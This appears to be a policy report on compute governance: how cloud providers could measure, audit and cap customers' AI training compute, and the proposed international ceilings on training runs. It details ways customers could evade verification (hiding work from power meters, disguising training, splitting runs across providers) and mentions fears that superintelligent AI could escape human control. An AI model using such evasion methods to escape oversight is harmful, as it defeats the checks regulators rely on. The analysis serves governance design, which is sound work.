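Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days under a contract that limits it to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Each chip has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so at full speed the cluster would do 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. At 30% utilisation it does about 1.5 × 10^25, which is within the limit, and at 50% it does about 2.6 × 10^25, which is over it. The bill is for 14.4 million GPU-hours in both cases. The customer has broken the limit if its average utilisation was above 39%, and both 30% and 50% are plausible for a large training run.

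If the provider can't measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald would let it assume a default figure or infer one from power use. The provider would report this customer if it assumed 50% utilisation but not if it assumed 30%. A provider that profits from extra use has a reason to prefer the lower default.

Utilisation is hard to measure. Nvidia's software defines "GPU utilisation" as the share of time in which the chip was doing anything at all, so a chip running at 30% of its peak speed can show 100%. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that H100s also contain counters for operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure meter built into the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

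The peak speed in the formula is also uncertain, since it doubles on an H100 if the customer's code uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Experts also use different figures for the same chip. Heim and colleagues calculate that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, which implies a peak of about 630 trillion operations a second. With the 990 trillion used here, 38,000 chips would be enough. A contract therefore has to specify the peak speed for each type of chip and number format.

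Power readings are a tempting substitute, because every operation uses energy. But the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, and whoever runs the chips can change all of these. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much computation an operator could hide from a power meter. If the chips have enough free time, the most it can hide is

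hidden operations = [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + ΔE] / r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation could plausibly use, ΔE is the uncertainty about energy used for other things, such as cooling, and r_hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation could use. The operator does its declared work with as little energy as possible, lets the verifier believe that the work took much more, and uses the difference for hidden work.

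On A100s, the hidden work in the worst case equaled 116% of the machine's maximum output in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41%. If the same held for the 10,000 H100s, the customer could hide 2.1 × 10^25 operations, more than its entire limit. Power readings alone are therefore a poor way to tell whether this customer broke its limit. The worst case falls to 5.9% under the tightest restrictions that Kimpson and colleagues considered, which include letting the verifier rerun the declared work.

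The parties could avoid most of these disputes by agreeing on a utilisation figure in advance. If the contract counts every hour at 50%, the customer reaches its limit on day 47, however efficiently its code runs. A customer running at 60% gets 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth more than the limit, but both sides can calculate the contractual total from the bill. A customer with less efficient code would want the right to prove a lower figure.

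A customer's total compute is also an upper bound on the size of any single training run. If the customer used 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP over the 60 days, no run in that period was larger, but the customer may have used the compute to run 50 small experiments and serve a chatbot. To enforce a cap on individual training runs, the provider also needs to know what the chips were doing.

### What a provider can see

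Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial cloud providers in late 2023 and early 2024 and read the privacy policies of several. They found that providers already collect most of the information needed for compute accounting.

| Information | Do providers collect it? | What it helps to establish | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Who the customer is | Yes, with false details |
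| Chips rented and hours used | Yes | The most compute the customer can have used | Hardly at all |
| A cluster's power use and network traffic | Yes | The kind and amount of work | Yes, but the work probably runs slower |
| Processor and memory activity in each server | Some do | The kind and amount of work | Yes, but the work probably runs slower |
| Code, data and training settings | No | What the customer is making | Not applicable |

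The provider therefore can't see what the work is for. Training a model to forecast the weather may look much the same from outside as training one to attack computer networks. The provider can ask the customer to declare the work's purpose and compare the answer with the customer's line of business. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of that check as low, because someone with moderate resources can set up a company whose business would explain heavy use.

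Some chips, including the H100, have a protected mode that can produce signed evidence about the code running on them. In principle, a customer could use this evidence to prove how much compute a run took without revealing its code or data. Heim and colleagues considered this approach promising in 2024 but noted that nobody had fully tested it in commercial use.

### Telling training from other work

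The simplest test is size, since a customer with tens of thousands of closely linked chips is more likely than most to be training a large model. But serving a popular model to the public also takes many chips, so researchers have recently looked for differences in how chips behave during training and serving.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU and trained a classifier to distinguish training from other work. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work.

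Even that false-alarm rate would cause many unnecessary investigations. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are undeclared training runs. If the same rates apply, the classifier will catch nearly all 20, but it will also flag about 30 of the other 980. About three in five of the flagged customers will have done nothing wrong, so the provider would need to investigate further before cutting anyone off.

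Accuracy also falls when customers try to hide what they are running. Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognise them. In the last round, the evader could study the classifier, and detection rates for disguises it had not been trained on ranged from 43% to 87%. The hardest cases to detect used a single GPU. When training ran on several GPUs, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it, because traffic between the chips was hard to disguise. This is encouraging for caps on large runs, although the biggest machine in the tests had only eight GPUs.

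Other researchers have measured the electric current flowing into a chip, which the chip's own software can't falsify. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded five-second samples. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The main sign of training was the weight update, which doesn't happen during inference.

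The classifier detected three of the four disguises tested at least 99% of the time. The fourth disguise mixed small weight updates with a lot of ordinary inference, and the classifier detected it only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule based on the brief drop in power during an update raised the detection rate to at least 98%.

Disguising a training run also makes it slower and more expensive. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by between 28% and 69%. At the upper end, the 60-day run on 10,000 chips would take 195 days, and at $3 per GPU-hour its cost would rise from $43 million to about $141 million. A developer racing its rivals might not accept the delay, but one with no legal way to do the run might.

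A verifier can also record what permitted work looks like and flag anything different, so it doesn't have to anticipate every way of disguising prohibited work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with a very small model. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the samples that contained training. It also caught all 188 periods of training hidden among inference in a day of recordings, usually within about three seconds. But it depends on a reference recording that contains only permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the system stopped detecting training that ran alongside inference and gave no sign that it had failed.

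None of these experiments comes close to the scale of a frontier training run. Rahman and Tajdari's list of ordinary training runs also has no category for reinforcement learning, which looks more like inference.

A cloud provider can usually trust its readings of a customer's compute use, because it runs the software underneath the customer's programs. But a regulator checking the provider can't rely on readings the provider controls, and Rahman and Tajdari say the regulator would need chips that protect the readings from tampering.

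In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest a way to avoid classifying every job. A data centre would keep a register of what its chips did, let a verifier confirm as much of it as possible, and show that the unconfirmed chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. If the customer with 10,000 H100s could account for 90% of its chip-hours, the other 10% would allow at most about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 50% utilisation. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the network connections between groups of chips so that they can carry text but not the much larger exchanges of data in a big training run. A provider could offer customers like these a cluster built only for inference.

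### How an audit would work

Under the procedure Avellar and Grunewald propose, the provider first gathers its allocation logs and billing records for the period, and any readings of utilisation or power, and links them to each customer. It applies the formula to each customer's jobs, then adds up the jobs and checks their hours against the hours it billed. Twice a year, it sends the totals and supporting records to BIS or to an independent auditor accredited by BIS. To limit the burden, the audits could cover only customers who exceed some number of GPU-hours a quarter in countries where the risk of forbidden use is high.

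Although this is called an audit, the provider does nearly all the work itself, so a provider that had sold too much compute would have to report its own violation. Comparing logs with bills catches honest mistakes, but a dishonest provider could leave a customer out of both.

An outside auditor could make this harder by starting from the number of chips the provider owns. A provider with 20,000 chips has about 88 million chip-hours in half a year. If it reports 60 million hours of customer use, it has to explain the other 28 million as idle time, repairs or its own work. BIS has shipment figures, but they don't show how many chips are at a site today, so someone would also have to inspect the data centre.

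Inspectors can also be fooled. In the Super Micro smuggling case, US prosecutors allege that the smugglers left dummy servers in place of the real ones, with copied labels and serial numbers. One of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the machines actually work.

The researchers rate the audits as "novel", because nobody uses them yet, and relatively invasive. They also rate them as moderately effective, meaning that they give real assurance but a sophisticated customer could evade them. These ratings are based on the researchers' judgement, not on trials. The researchers think audits could start within about a year, but BIS is short of staff and money and has no system for accrediting auditors.

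A report every six months would come too late to stop most training runs. If the 60-day run began on 1 January, it would end on 1 March, and BIS would learn of it after 30 June. The audit could lead to a penalty or a refusal to supply more chips, but the model would already exist. Ansari describes an earlier proposal by researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim under which providers would count chip-hours as customers use them and issue warnings when usage reaches set fractions of a limit. Providers already know how many chips each customer has at any moment, so counting this way would avoid the delays in cloud billing data.

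When Avellar and Grunewald wrote, US export rules did not directly cover cloud access, and the two presented the audits as preparation for rules that might. The rules began to cover it directly in November 2026 with the 12 million TPP limit, which an auditor can check without estimating utilisation. The full formula would matter if BIS also used its licences to limit total FLOP.

### Who may inspect what under current contracts

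A provider has limited rights to inspect its customers' work. Under the terms that Heim and colleagues reviewed, providers may collect billing and performance data, but they look at customers' code or data only with permission or when they have to keep the cluster running or obey a legal order. A provider that suspected the customer with 10,000 H100s of breaking its limit could count the chip-hours, but it couldn't demand the training logs needed to tell whether utilisation was 30% or 50%.

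Providers could include a right to audit customers in their contracts, as Katten advised after the November rule. The clause would have to make the customer keep its logs, including the number format of each run, and treat a refusal to produce them as a breach. Otherwise, the customer could delete the only records that would settle the question.

Customers in regulated industries have stronger rights to inspect their providers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, a bank that relies on a cloud provider for a critical function must have a contract that lets the bank, its appointed auditor and its regulator inspect the provider. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. EU supervisors can also inspect the providers they designate as critical and fine those that don't cooperate.

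The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which aims to stop failures at cloud companies from disrupting banks, shows that a law can require cloud companies to accept outside inspectors as a condition of selling to an industry. DORA doesn't let anyone measure how much compute an AI developer uses, and a bank's right to inspect its cloud provider doesn't extend to the provider's other customers. A similar law for AI could require any contract above a certain number of chips to give the regulator access to usage records.

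*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar system. Large providers would have to verify customers above a threshold, log their use and refuse compute to those they could not verify. Regulators would inspect the customer records, usage logs and system settings. In the EU, the AI Office can already request documents from model developers. If it could obtain both a developer's stated training compute and the bills from its provider, it could compare them.

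### Confidentiality

AI developers have good reason to object to close monitoring. Some cloud companies also build models, so a developer that shares detailed usage data may show a competitor how large its next model is and when it will be ready. Some customers handle legally protected medical or financial data.

People can infer a lot about a customer's work from detailed compute readings, so the readings need nearly as much protection as the code. The usual reply is that compute accounting doesn't require anyone to read code or data, and Rahman and Tajdari call their readings "content-agnostic" because power and temperature don't contain a customer's text or model weights. That is true of the readings themselves, but Kimpson and colleagues cite research that recovered the design of models from a chip's magnetic field and from power readings available to software. Gargiulo and Kulp cite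 work that reconstructed users' text from the way a model divided its work among its parts.

A provider can reduce the risk by sharing less. A monthly total in FLOP reveals far less than second-by-second recordings, which the provider could delete after calculating the total. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Alternatively, an independent auditor could see the detailed records and tell the provider only whether the customer had stayed within its limit. This would suit a customer whose cloud provider is also a rival, but it wouldn't help much if the customer distrusted the government that accredited the auditor.

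Foreign customers often object to the US government having access to their data. Heim and colleagues point out that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to demand access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and that European courts have twice struck down agreements for sending personal data to the United States. They suggest that providers could report a European customer to its own government, which would share some of the information with the US government. Otherwise, customers might move to providers in countries with weaker reporting requirements.

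### Totals across several providers

A cap on total work has the same gap as the US limit when a customer rents from several providers. Suppose the developer splits its 10,000 H100s among three cloud companies, with 4,000 at the first and 3,000 at each of the others. At 50% utilisation over 60 days, it uses about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP at the first and 0.8 × 10^25 at each of the others. Each provider sees usage well within the cap of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, although the total is 2.6 × 10^25.

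The developer can train for a while at one provider, save the unfinished model and continue at the next, which is easy and costs little extra. Or it can train at all three at the same time and regularly combine the results, which saves time but requires the sites to exchange large amounts of data.

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose a method to catch both. Each provider verifies who its customers are and reports any job that exceeds a threshold for total operations, operations per second or the speed of connections between servers. The threshold for total operations has to be far below the legal limit to catch the pieces of a larger run. For a limit of 10^26 operations, they suggest reporting jobs above 10^24. A central body then adds up each customer's successive jobs, and any simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data.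 If the combined total or speed is too high, it investigates.

The speed test catches a developer that tries to keep each piece small by working slowly. Seferis and Fist assume that nobody will spend more than about 18 months training a frontier model, so they would investigate anyone with enough computing speed to finish in three or four years. Finishing a run of 10^26 operations in three years takes about 1,070 H100s at peak speed, not much more than the US limit allows at one site without a licence. Many customers rent that many chips for ordinary work, so the central body would have to clear many innocent ones. Seferis and Fist accept more false alarms because they expect that only a handful of companies can afford frontier training.

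They also assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host such training. But a developer that splits a run needs only providers that can host a piece of it, and many smaller cloud companies can. Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models needs roughly ten times as much compute as the last, so if the limit is just above today's models, a developer would have to split the next model's training among more than ten providers. That protection disappears if the developer wants to exceed the limit by only 30%, as in the example.

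Better methods for training across distant sites would also weaken detection. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, combined its results only once every 38 minutes, and that a developer could vary the timing to hide the pattern. For a model with 100 billion two-byte parameters, each exchange would involve about 200 gigabytes. Spread over 38 minutes, that is 0.7 gigabits a second, less than some home internet connections can carry. Seferis and Fist argue that the total data sent would still stand out, since an ordinary training run has little reason to send data elsewhere. They concede that their method would fail if developers could train parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end.

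Both this method and the audits that Avellar and Grunewald propose depend on providers pooling their records. Avellar and Grunewald compare this to US banks sharing information to detect fraud and other financial crime. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets banks tell each other about customers they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism, and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. Banks can choose whether to take part, but a scheme for compute would probably have to be compulsory, because a developer wanting to evade a cap would take its business to a provider that had stayed out.

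Sharing records could also harm competition. If cloud providers could see one another's sales, each would know its rivals' customers and spare capacity, which would make it easier to keep prices high. Heim and colleagues warn that such sharing could raise antitrust problems. Providers could instead send their records to a central body that told them only when a customer had reached its limit.

Seferis and Fist would replace customers' names with identifiers to protect their privacy. But all the providers would have to use the same identifier for a customer so that its jobs could be added up. Someone would then have to keep a list of which identifier belonged to whom. So few companies rent 100,000 chips that people in the industry could often guess the name anyway. The scheme would also have to identify customers' owners, since a developer could otherwise rent from each provider through a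 different subsidiary. It would still miss any chips that the developer owned.

### US plans to make providers report

The United States has been trying to get cloud companies to identify foreign customers since 2021, originally to prevent cyberattacks. That year, Executive Order 13984 directed the Department of Commerce to write rules requiring the companies to verify those customers' identities.

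President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 extended the idea to AI. It required cloud providers to report when a foreign customer used their services to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Companies also had to report the location and computing power of any cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s at peak speed.

In early 2024, Commerce proposed rules to carry out both orders. The rules would have required US providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of all their foreign customers and the people who owned them, and to report large training runs. Critics objected mostly to the identity checks. In 2023, a committee that advises the president on telecommunications had warned that checking every foreign customer would do little to stop cyberattacks and could harm privacy and the competitiveness of US cloud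 companies. Heim and colleagues favoured checking only the few customers that rent enough compute to train frontier models.

They also pointed out that the plan applied only to foreign customers. American developers had to report their own large runs, and their cloud providers had no duty to confirm the figures. The order let the government require providers to cut off foreign customers who had used cloud services for cyberattacks, but it did not explicitly give the government power to stop a training run because the model might be dangerous.

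President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which ended the instruction to Commerce to require reports on training runs. The identity checks rested on the separate 2021 order, so Commerce could still pursue them. In May 2025, BIS warned Americans that they might need a licence to help train a model if they knew it would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This gives a cloud company a reason to ask customers from those countries about their work, but the licence requirement depends on what the company knows about the model's purpose, not on the amount of compute.

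Rented capacity triggers the November 2026 rule, so governments still depend on developers' own figures for total training compute. Ansari found in April 2026 that the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check those figures.

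## Proposed legal ceilings on training runs and the role of cloud providers

Several proposals would prohibit any developer from using more than a set amount of compute in a training run, which no rule in force does. Their supporters fear that AI much more capable than people could escape human control and perhaps cause human extinction, so they want governments to act before anyone builds it. They chose to limit compute because nobody can tell what a model will be able to do until it exists. Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a developer can estimate the compute for a run in advance, and that a cloud provider can verify it without learning the developer's secrets.

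### Four ceilings and the reasons for them

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a ceiling of 10^27 operations for training. Aguirre chose that number because it was larger than any training run at the time, and he accepts that another may prove better. At 40% utilisation and $3 per GPU-hour, a run of that size on H100s costs about $2 billion. His count includes the compute behind any larger model whose answers the developer used as training data, so distilling a huge model into a small one wouldn't avoid the ceiling. A second limit, of 10^20 FLOP/s, applies to how fast a finished system runs, not to training clusters. The US government would act first, then negotiate an agreement with China and other countries that make advanced chips. A new international agency could later raise or lower the limits.

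*A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of eight proposals, gives the plan's ceilings as 10^27 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s. National regulators would license developers well below those levels. The plan also bans AI that improves itself and requires developers to justify the safety of their systems. Miotti had earlier helped draft *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*.

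The same comparison lists a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP for *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which Koopmanschap co-wrote with Ananthi Al Ramiah and others. The paper is less definite, mentioning 10^25 as an initial ceiling in other regulatory proposals, where crossing it brings closer scrutiny. Under its proposal, an expert panel would revise the threshold using a broad set of capability tests, and could lower it if a model matched an earlier score with less compute.

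*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes by far the lowest ceiling. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and cap further training of existing models at 10^23. Every 8-bit operation would count in full, so a developer couldn't double its allowance by changing the number format, as it can under the US limit on rented chips. The United States and China would run the agreement together, and each could veto changes.

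The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the four researchers work, has explained that it prefers to stop early because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take. The ceiling is slightly below the roughly 4 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model, which leaves some room for algorithms to improve before a treaty takes effect. A training run at the ceiling would cost about $1 million, so the ban would affect many start-ups as well as the largest companies. People could still use the 50 to 100 models that had been trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025.

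| Proposal | Ban on training above | Limit on speed | Oversight begins at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s, for running a model | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | None listed | None listed |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | None | 10^22 FLOP or more than 16 H100s |

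The US limit of 12 million TPP, or about 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 16 bits, is 47 times the capacity of 16 H100s. At 40% utilisation, chips with that total capacity would take more than a century to perform 10^27 operations.

Even a ceiling of 10^27 operations may soon be strict. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* forecast that training runs of 2 × 10^29 operations, 200 times larger, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade.

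### What cloud providers would have to do

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only *A Narrow Path* and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* include know-your-customer checks by compute providers. Under a licensing system like that of *A Narrow Path*, providers would rent large clusters only to developers who show a licence, and would report how much compute those developers used.

If a developer rented 10,000 H100s under a ceiling of 10^25 floating-point operations, it could reach the ceiling on day 29 at 40% utilisation. The provider could suspend the run then, or refuse from the start to rent that many chips for more than 29 days. Even CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI, which is protective of the customer, allows suspension when a regulator demands it, so a law could give the provider a right to suspend that the contract alone doesn't.

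Aguirre's proposal leaves the provider less discretion. The "custodian" of the hardware, which for rented chips would usually be the cloud company, must report the total computation done on it. Any cluster above 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s, also needs regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. If the governor withholds permission, the chips stop, regardless of what the customer offers to pay. The limits apply to companies that create or host models, not to the people who use them.

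The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would subject cloud data centres to inspection. Owners could keep their chips but would have to declare every cluster above 16 H100s, and the government would update the register every 90 days. Before any run above 10^22 operations, inspectors would get supervised access to all the training code and data. A US inspector and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

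That would be a big change for cloud companies. An expert quoted in *On the Compute Governance Era and What Has to Come After* points out that Netflix rents computing from Amazon, a direct competitor in video, because it trusts that Amazon can't see its work. An AI developer, however, would have to show its most valuable secrets to two governments.

### Prohibition, liability and taxes

None of the four plans would let a developer pay to exceed the ceiling, and Koopmanschap and Barten's list of policies from eight proposals includes no charge or tax on compute. Weitzman's argument for fixed quantities when a harm sets in sharply helps explain this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* mentions fines for data centres, but only as punishment for violations.

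Aguirre's liability proposal comes closest to using a price. It would make developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems strictly liable, which means they would pay for any harm even if they weren't careless. Liability would be joint, so a victim could sue any of the companies responsible. These might include a cloud company that hosted the system, which would give it a reason to check its customers. A developer could escape strict liability by using no more than a tenth of the compute the ceilings allow, or by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably safe.

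The compute exemption for a training run ends at 10^26 operations or lower. Exceeding it exposes a developer to liability, but nobody knows the amount in advance. If a developer sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion of damage, its expected liability is $100 million, which may be far less than it hopes to earn. A small company couldn't pay $100 billion. Aguirre would therefore hold executives personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and let judges halt dangerous work. He doesn't think liability alone can prevent large-scale harm, so he keeps the ceiling. He also discusses taxing AI companies, but to share their profits with the public, not to reduce their use of compute.

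### Data centres outside the cloud market

A rule that applies only to cloud contracts can't stop a developer that trains on its own chips, so all four proposals also cover compute that isn't rented. To enforce such a rule, a regulator first has to find the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide to the companies that own them. They expect that many of the others are traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

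Whether a hidden data centre could break a ceiling depends on its size. The times below assume 40% utilisation.

| H100s at the site | How easy it is to find | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Has cooling equipment like a supermarket's or hotel's | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
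| 10,000 | Usually visible to satellites unless someone hides it | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP is fairly easy to police, because exceeding it in a reasonable time takes a site that is difficult to hide. A developer could exceed a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP within a month at a site that looks like a supermarket from above. The strictest proposal therefore needs the most intrusive detection methods, including interviews, reviews of sales records and rewards for whistleblowers.

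The evidence on satellite detection of data centres is thin and comes mainly from one open study. Its classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts, which is roughly the power 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but MIRI concedes that probably nobody can reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s. It set its threshold at 16 partly because that many H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 operations, even at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation.

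### Providers abroad and training across distant sites

A developer can also rent from a provider in a country without a ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together but nobody else did, the next competitor might need a couple of years. The agreement they propose would therefore deny AI chips to countries that stayed out. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it is also the only one of the eight proposals that would limit those countries' access to cloud computing. Like the US rule on Chinese customers, denying chips puts pressure only on data centres that want more chips.

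Another way to avoid a ceiling is to spread one training run over many sites. The law firm Fenwick warned about this in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. Fenwick read President Biden's 2023 order as counting a run of 10^26 operations only if the run took place in a single very large data centre with fast connections. Google and others were already developing ways to train over slower connections.

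The draft by Scher and colleagues closes that gap in principle. It treats chips as one cluster if they work on the same job, wherever they are and however slow the connection. It also limits the memory of an unmonitored cluster to that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. A model with a trillion two-byte parameters needs 2,000 gigabytes for its weights alone, so one small site couldn't hold it.

But the inspectors would still have to notice that the sites were connected. Twelve groups of 16 H100s, each in a separate ordinary building, would cost about $6 million in total and could together reach 10^24 operations in about two months if they lost no time exchanging data. If the sites combined their results as rarely as those that trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet, the traffic might not attract attention. A run of 10^27 operations would need a thousand times as much computation, so this approach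 would be far less practical under the looser ceilings.

### Algorithms that need less compute

Any fixed ceiling on training compute weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite research that found the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven.

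If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, a ceiling of 10^24 operations would after two years allow a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10^24 operations today. To keep ability constant, governments would have to lower the ceiling to about 4 × 10^21 after five years. Sixteen H100s can perform that many operations in three days. Governments would then be trying to monitor clusters that individuals can afford, and eventually home computers. MIRI adds that recent progress seems to be much faster than threefold a year.

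Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it do more computation while it works on a question, which a ceiling on training doesn't limit. *Beyond the Threshold* argues that a model could become risky through efficient design or heavy computation in use without passing the EU's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Aguirre's limit on running speed partly addresses this, but at 10^20 FLOP/s it would affect only very large systems.

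Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better methods for training general models, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. For runs above 10^22 operations, inspectors would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Scher's team estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. A cloud provider could do little to enforce this part of the agreement, since someone can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard and test it on a handful of chips.

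### Limits built into the chips

A limit inside the chip would work wherever the chip was and whoever owned it. Aguirre describes several such limits. A chip could refuse to connect to any chip outside an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could confirm its location by answering a coded message. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip could also run on a prepaid licence for a fixed number of operations and stop when the licence ran out. It could require signatures from several governments to renew the licence, so that no country could renew it alone.

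Similar controls exist in other products. Apple can lock a stolen phone remotely, and Intel sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Aguirre thinks current AI chips already have the hardware for a first version of such controls.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, are less optimistic. They rate the readiness of chip-level controls as low, meaning the technology lacks a working prototype or a clear design. The two views may be compatible, because a licence check that stops an honest company is much easier to build than one that withstands a government with the chip in its own laboratory. Scher and colleagues expect the stronger kind to take two to five years to develop. Adding it to existing chips might take another one or two years, while waiting for new chips to replace the old ones might take about four.

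Replacing 20.2 million chips sooner would cost roughly $630 billion at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s. New software for existing chips would be much cheaper, but it works only if owners install it, so regulators would still have to know where the chips were. Chip-level licences would also give whoever controlled the signatures the power to switch off other people's computers. Aguirre admits that this resembles nationalising compute, though he prefers it to governments and companies merging their most powerful AI projects.

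Controls on whole data centres are closer to being ready. Barnett and colleagues give their top readiness grade to measures such as off-switches and limits on connections between chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can always cut the power to a site. For the next few years, the companies that run data centres would have to do most of the enforcement, including for chips they don't own. Scher and colleagues would let governments move small private clusters into larger monitored sites, where the owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

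### The case against a strict ceiling

The most obvious objection to a ceiling is that it would prevent useful models as well as dangerous ones. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up some benefits, hurt the AI industry and end the US lead. They would exempt work such as medical technology and self-driving cars, and let people keep using existing models. Aguirre argues that specialised tools can provide most of what people want from AI. He admits that some cures would be delayed, but says that humanity would still get them, whereas it might not survive a mistake. That argument is strong if the risk of extinction is anywhere near the 10% that Scher and colleagues take as their starting point, but much weaker for someone who thinks the risk is tiny, because some people would die waiting for those cures.

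Critics also worry about giving governments so much power. A system that tracks chips, inspects training data and monitors researchers could be useful to an authoritarian state. Scher and colleagues reply that without a ceiling, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. They propose narrow legal powers and shared international control as safeguards. But the two countries with vetoes would also have the largest AI industries, and smaller countries would have little protection if both exempted themselves.

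The third problem is that the ceilings go out of date. Progress increases the number of runs large enough to matter and makes each operation more productive. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, so an authority with that ceiling would have more than a hundred projects to stop or watch. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their proposed technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it, so either country could block a permanent reduction.

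An online comment on MIRI's explanation raised the possibility that someone could build a superintelligence with 10^20 operations, about 27 hours on one H100. No government could realistically enforce a ceiling low enough to prevent that. The research ban is meant to keep the compute requirement from falling that far, but it can't help if an algorithm that efficient already exists.

There is also little political support for such a low number. Another commenter noted that 10^24 is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. MIRI's researchers agree that governments aren't ready to sign, and suggest starting with reporting and transparency. *New AI Safety Treaty Paper Out* describes a less demanding treaty, under which crossing a compute threshold would trigger rigorous oversight instead of a ban. A cloud provider could then keep supplying a very large run if the developer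 met the conditions.
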